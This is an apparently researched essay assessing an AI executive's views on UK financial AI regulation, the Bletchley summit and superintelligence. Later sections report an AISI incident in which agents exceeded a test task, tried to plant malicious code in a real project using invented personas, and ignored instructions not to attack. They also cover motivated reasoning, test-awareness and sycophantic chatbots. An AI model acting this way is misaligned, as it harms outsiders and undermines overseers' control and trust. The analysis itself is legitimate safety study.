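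In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait and see" approach. All three rejected the charge, saying existing rules already applied to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026). The Bank had also made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, and was working with other countries' authorities to simulate whether AI trading agents might all sell at once and deepen a crisis.

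The committee also wanted the government to designate the biggest AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let financial regulators set requirements for them directly. The Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions within the year. Designation would deal with part of the supplier problem, but it is for companies whose failure could threaten the whole financial system. A supplier of Mind Foundry's size would almost certainly fall outside it, even if its pricing model was badly biased.

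In July the FCA published the Mills Review, in which Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, examined how AI could change retail finance by 2030. A survey of more than 5,000 people for the review found that 20% were likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set, which the FCA says is equivalent to 11 million adults. When the review came out, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, defended the regulator's reliance on the Consumer Duty and on the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business.

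The review's conclusions support Mullins only in part. The lawyers Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) explain in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that the review found the UK's framework of broad principles a credible foundation for AI in finance. But it also found that supervisors can no longer look at one firm at a time, because many firms now depend on the same AI systems. Mullins's claim that the risk lies in use doesn't account for this danger, because fifty insurers could each use the same model carefully and still all fail together if it went wrong.

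The review recommended that the FCA reconsider its "perimeter", the boundary between the activities it regulates and those it doesn't. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected the FCA to do this within three to six months, and to leave the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime unchanged.

TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* said the industry group's members wanted clarity about how existing rules apply to particular uses, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved. The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 with *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practices from its work with firms. It warned them about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). In November it said that AI agents, which can act for a customer without asking about each step, need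 clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026).

The FCA has kept to its existing rules throughout, which fits the approach Mullins praised. He also expected industry regulators to understand "quickly and relatively easily" what difference AI makes. Whether they have done so is harder to judge from outside. The FCA's collection of examples appeared about three years after he said this, but a regulator may understand a technology long before it publishes guidance.

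The FCA may turn to enforcement next. GLACIS quotes it as saying it will intervene in "egregious failures that are not dealt with", which suggests a high threshold. But Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect action over problems the regulator has detected at more than 200 companies. The FCA would have to base any penalty on its binding rules, such as the Consumer Duty, because departing from the October examples does not in itself break a rule.

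## The Bletchley summit and Mullins's view of frontier AI risk

The most capable general-purpose models, which the UK government calls frontier AI, fall outside its sector-led approach. They were the subject of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Mullins has made no known public statement about the summit, but he discussed the fears behind it on the podcast Beauty At Work, where he told listeners not to worry about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

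### What the summit produced

The summit brought together about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a record of the first day's discussions, opens with the risk that people could misuse frontier AI in ways that threaten global safety. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reports that 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised shared risks from frontier AI and promised to cooperate on research and on reducing those risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed its statement that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. But the Declaration placed no obligations on developers, and ITPro criticised the lack of steps towards regulation.

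The practical results were a little more substantial. The countries agreed to produce a "State of the Science" report on what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses, according to Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). The UK also launched the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and leading companies made a voluntary agreement to let governments test new models before release.

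Critics thought the summit neglected harms that AI was already causing. More than 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress, had called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, also spoke about such harms in London on the summit's first day, arguing that when an older man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, the threat is existential for him. Her example comes from insurance, Mullins's own field. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defended the summit in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, saying that the alternative was no event at all.

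In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the computer scientist Peta Masters worried that the leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists. Mullins has made a similar complaint, without blaming the companies. He thinks people who see AI as an alien intelligence can no longer judge what they should do with it.

Mullins wasn't alone in doubting that AI was about to take control. According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, the view at the summit's roundtables was that current systems needed human prompts and could do little in the real world, so people were more likely to hand over control than to lose it. Mind Foundry's unsigned blog post *AI Regulations around the World* (2025) says the summit moved AI safety "from the fringe to centre stage", though this is the company's view and isn't attributed to Mullins.

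### The superintelligence interview

The Beauty At Work interview dates from between July 2023, when Twitter became X, and early 2025. Mullins gives his username on X, and the host introduces him as Mind Foundry's chief executive. His joke about image generators that draw people with 20 fingers suggests the earlier part of that period. On 2 September 2025, the podcast released *Beauty, Responsibility, and the Future of AI*. This clip comes from the same conversation and still calls him chief executive, months after he had left, so it isn't evidence that he held the same opinion in September 2025.

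In the interview, Mullins says his "personal hard stance" is that "we're nowhere near super intelligence". His main reasons are that models don't persist between requests, are much simpler than a brain, and learn from less information than a four-year-old sees, and that people are frightened by machine-made text in a way they aren't by machine-made images.

Much of this is an argument about consciousness. Mullins says it is superstitious to expect current systems to become self-aware, and asks whether anyone would fear the same model if it ran on steam-driven gears. But superintelligence is a matter of ability, and the usual argument that it would be dangerous doesn't require it to feel anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, argue that a capable system with a badly chosen goal would have reason to resist being switched off, because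 it couldn't reach the goal once it was off. The same would be true of the steam-driven version if it were fast enough to act on its conclusions.

Mullins compares AI to a submarine, which doesn't swim but is very good at moving through water. A submarine can also sink a ship without experiencing anything, so his metaphor suggests that AI could do harm without having experiences either.

### Do his four reasons hold?

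A language model on its own starts afresh with each request. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because its software resends the earlier messages to the model each time. AI agents have further ways to carry work forward. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes "compaction", in which the system summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent in the July 2026 tests also left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Mullins may still be right about consciousness, since notes are not a continuous experience, but a plan can now continue beyond a single request, which matters more for safety.

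**Complexity.** A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Kimi K2, a large Chinese model from 2025 whose size is public, has one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A parameter is not equivalent to a connection in the brain, but on this crude measure Mullins is right, since the brain is about 100 times more complex. But complexity is a poor guide to ability. Mullins mentions in the same interview that chess programs beat grandmasters, and those programs are far simpler than any language model. In 2026, AI systems far less complex than a brain solved major open problems in mathematics.

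Mullins says his comparison of a language model's training data with what a four-year-old has taken in rests on "back-of-the-napkin math", but he doesn't give the figures. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made the same comparison with numbers. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the eyes send the brain 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes. A large language model of the time was trained on about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) of roughly two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. On these figures, the child has taken in nearly 60 times as much data as the model.

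The result depends heavily on the estimate for the eyes. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, two eyes deliver 2.5 megabytes a second, and the child's lead falls to about seven times. Much of that information is repetitive, since a child may look at the same wall for an hour. Children born blind learn to reason and speak without any of it. Developers also now train models on images and video as well as text.

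The comparison is better evidence about physical skills. Mullins observes that AI learned to produce art and poetry before it could do plumbing or lay bricks, as one would expect of systems trained on a great deal of text but with no experience of handling objects. The comparison doesn't show how good such a system can become at programming or mathematics, where most of the relevant knowledge is written down.

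Mullins thinks text scares people because only humans used to produce it, whereas people have had decades of computer graphics to get used to synthetic pictures. This may well explain the fear, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. A picture with 20 fingers is only displayed, but a model that writes text can also write commands, which an agent's software will run.

Mullins also argued that rapid progress doesn't mean a turning point is near, because a curve of this kind looks the same wherever one zooms in. That is true of exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant. But AISI reported in 2026 that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months and that the doubling time had shortened, so the curve for this narrow set of tasks doesn't look the same everywhere.

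Superintelligence has not arrived, so events haven't refuted Mullins's forecast. But his reasons didn't show how far away it was, and they offer little support for telling people not to worry.

### The risks he took seriously

Mullins was more worried about ordinary failures, such as wrongly accusing someone of fraud, which he said "could destroy someone's life". Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud.

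Even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than fraudsters, because fraud is rare. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 900 fraudsters and 1,980 honest customers, so more than two-thirds of the people it flags will be honest. Whether a false flag destroys anyone's life depends on what the insurer does next. The warning also applies to Mind Foundry's own fraud-detection tools.

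Mullins accepted that AI would do more and more work, and he wanted society to think about which work it should do. He preferred that it take on dangerous and repetitive tasks rather than creative ones. He didn't propose a policy to achieve this, and he admitted that creative tasks had been easier to automate.

He was much less concerned about deepfakes. He expected people to become immune to them, as they had to clickbait lists, and pointed out that states with a special-effects budget had been able to fake videos for decades. These are reasonable arguments about political deception, although fakes get harder to spot as the technology improves. They don't address sexual deepfakes, which can harm victims even if every viewer knows the video is fake.

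Mullins's strongest warning was about therapy chatbots. He understood their appeal, since therapists are expensive and many people can't get to see one. But he doubted that developers could stop a chatbot from encouraging bad behaviour, and thought one mistake might affect a million customers. He compared such a mistake to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, which released little radiation, and wondered whether a chatbot accident would end as mildly.

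The closest match came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot too eager to please. The company said the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Other cases have emerged through lawsuits by individual families. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

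Mullins was also right about scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The figure measures how many vulnerable people talk to the chatbot, not how many it harms, and some of them may benefit from the conversations.

He probably went too far in suggesting "we know that you can't" make such a system safe. In a Dartmouth College trial published in 2025, symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among adults who used Therabot, a purpose-built therapy chatbot, than among people on a waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, which would be hard to do for a million customers.

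The lawsuits also show a problem for sector-led regulation. Mullins was talking about products sold as therapy, which a health regulator could assess. But people also confide in ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, so it can serve as a therapist without anyone having approved it for that.

### Do the dangers come from people's decisions?

When asked what did worry him about AI, Mullins said the most dangerous decisions were those people made about how to use it. This fits his remark to Insurance Times that the risk lies in how AI is used. AISI's July 2026 incident is a good test of this idea because both the people involved and the model contributed to the incident.

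AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models to measure how well AI agents could solve it. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

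Many of the details support Mullins. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had no monitoring designed to catch this behaviour as it happened, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task couldn't be solved within its intended limits. AISI admitted it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

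People had made a similar mistake elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside company had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

The test conditions don't explain everything. AISI says the agent misbehaved in some runs even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They edited the agent's summary of its work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. But when left to continue the task with all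 16, it attacked every time. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often argued that the maintainer was simulated, and its bad arguments always favoured continuing with the task. For example, it treated a file intended for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm it.

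They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in at most 8% of runs, and two of them never did. Every model faced the same scenarios, so the differences must come largely from the models.

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5 but were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

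Mullins seems to have meant that the danger lies in how people choose to apply AI, and that claim is incomplete. AISI chose risky conditions for a legitimate test, but nobody there decided to attack a software project. The attack also didn't depend on the model being self-aware. According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task. Mullins could correctly reply that people also chose how to train Mythos 5, but if his claim covers every decision by every developer, it is little help in working out where to look for danger.

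### UK plans for binding rules

The UK still has no law aimed specifically at the developers of frontier models, though Labour promised binding rules for them in its 2024 manifesto. According to Mind Foundry's *AI Regulations around the World* (2026), ministers later signalled a Frontier AI Bill that would give AISI statutory powers, possibly including the power to test the most capable models before release. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October 2026 the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

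That month, the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power would not in itself require every frontier model to be tested before release.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. AISI has no legal right to see a model, developers don't have to report serious incidents, and the government lacks the power to stop a release. The committee recommended filling these gaps and placing a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also plans to examine how the UK could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure an international convention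 on AI safety.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new frontier AI law and said independent testing before release should not be compulsory. He argued that the UK could lose access to the best models if it acted alone (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026), and pointed out that frontier development is concentrated in the US and China (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created.

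The fear about access is understandable, because AISI can only run tests like July's if developers let it use their models with the safeguards off. But this also means a company can refuse. The EU already requires testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, although it has a much larger market to bargain with than the UK. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, maintains that parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.
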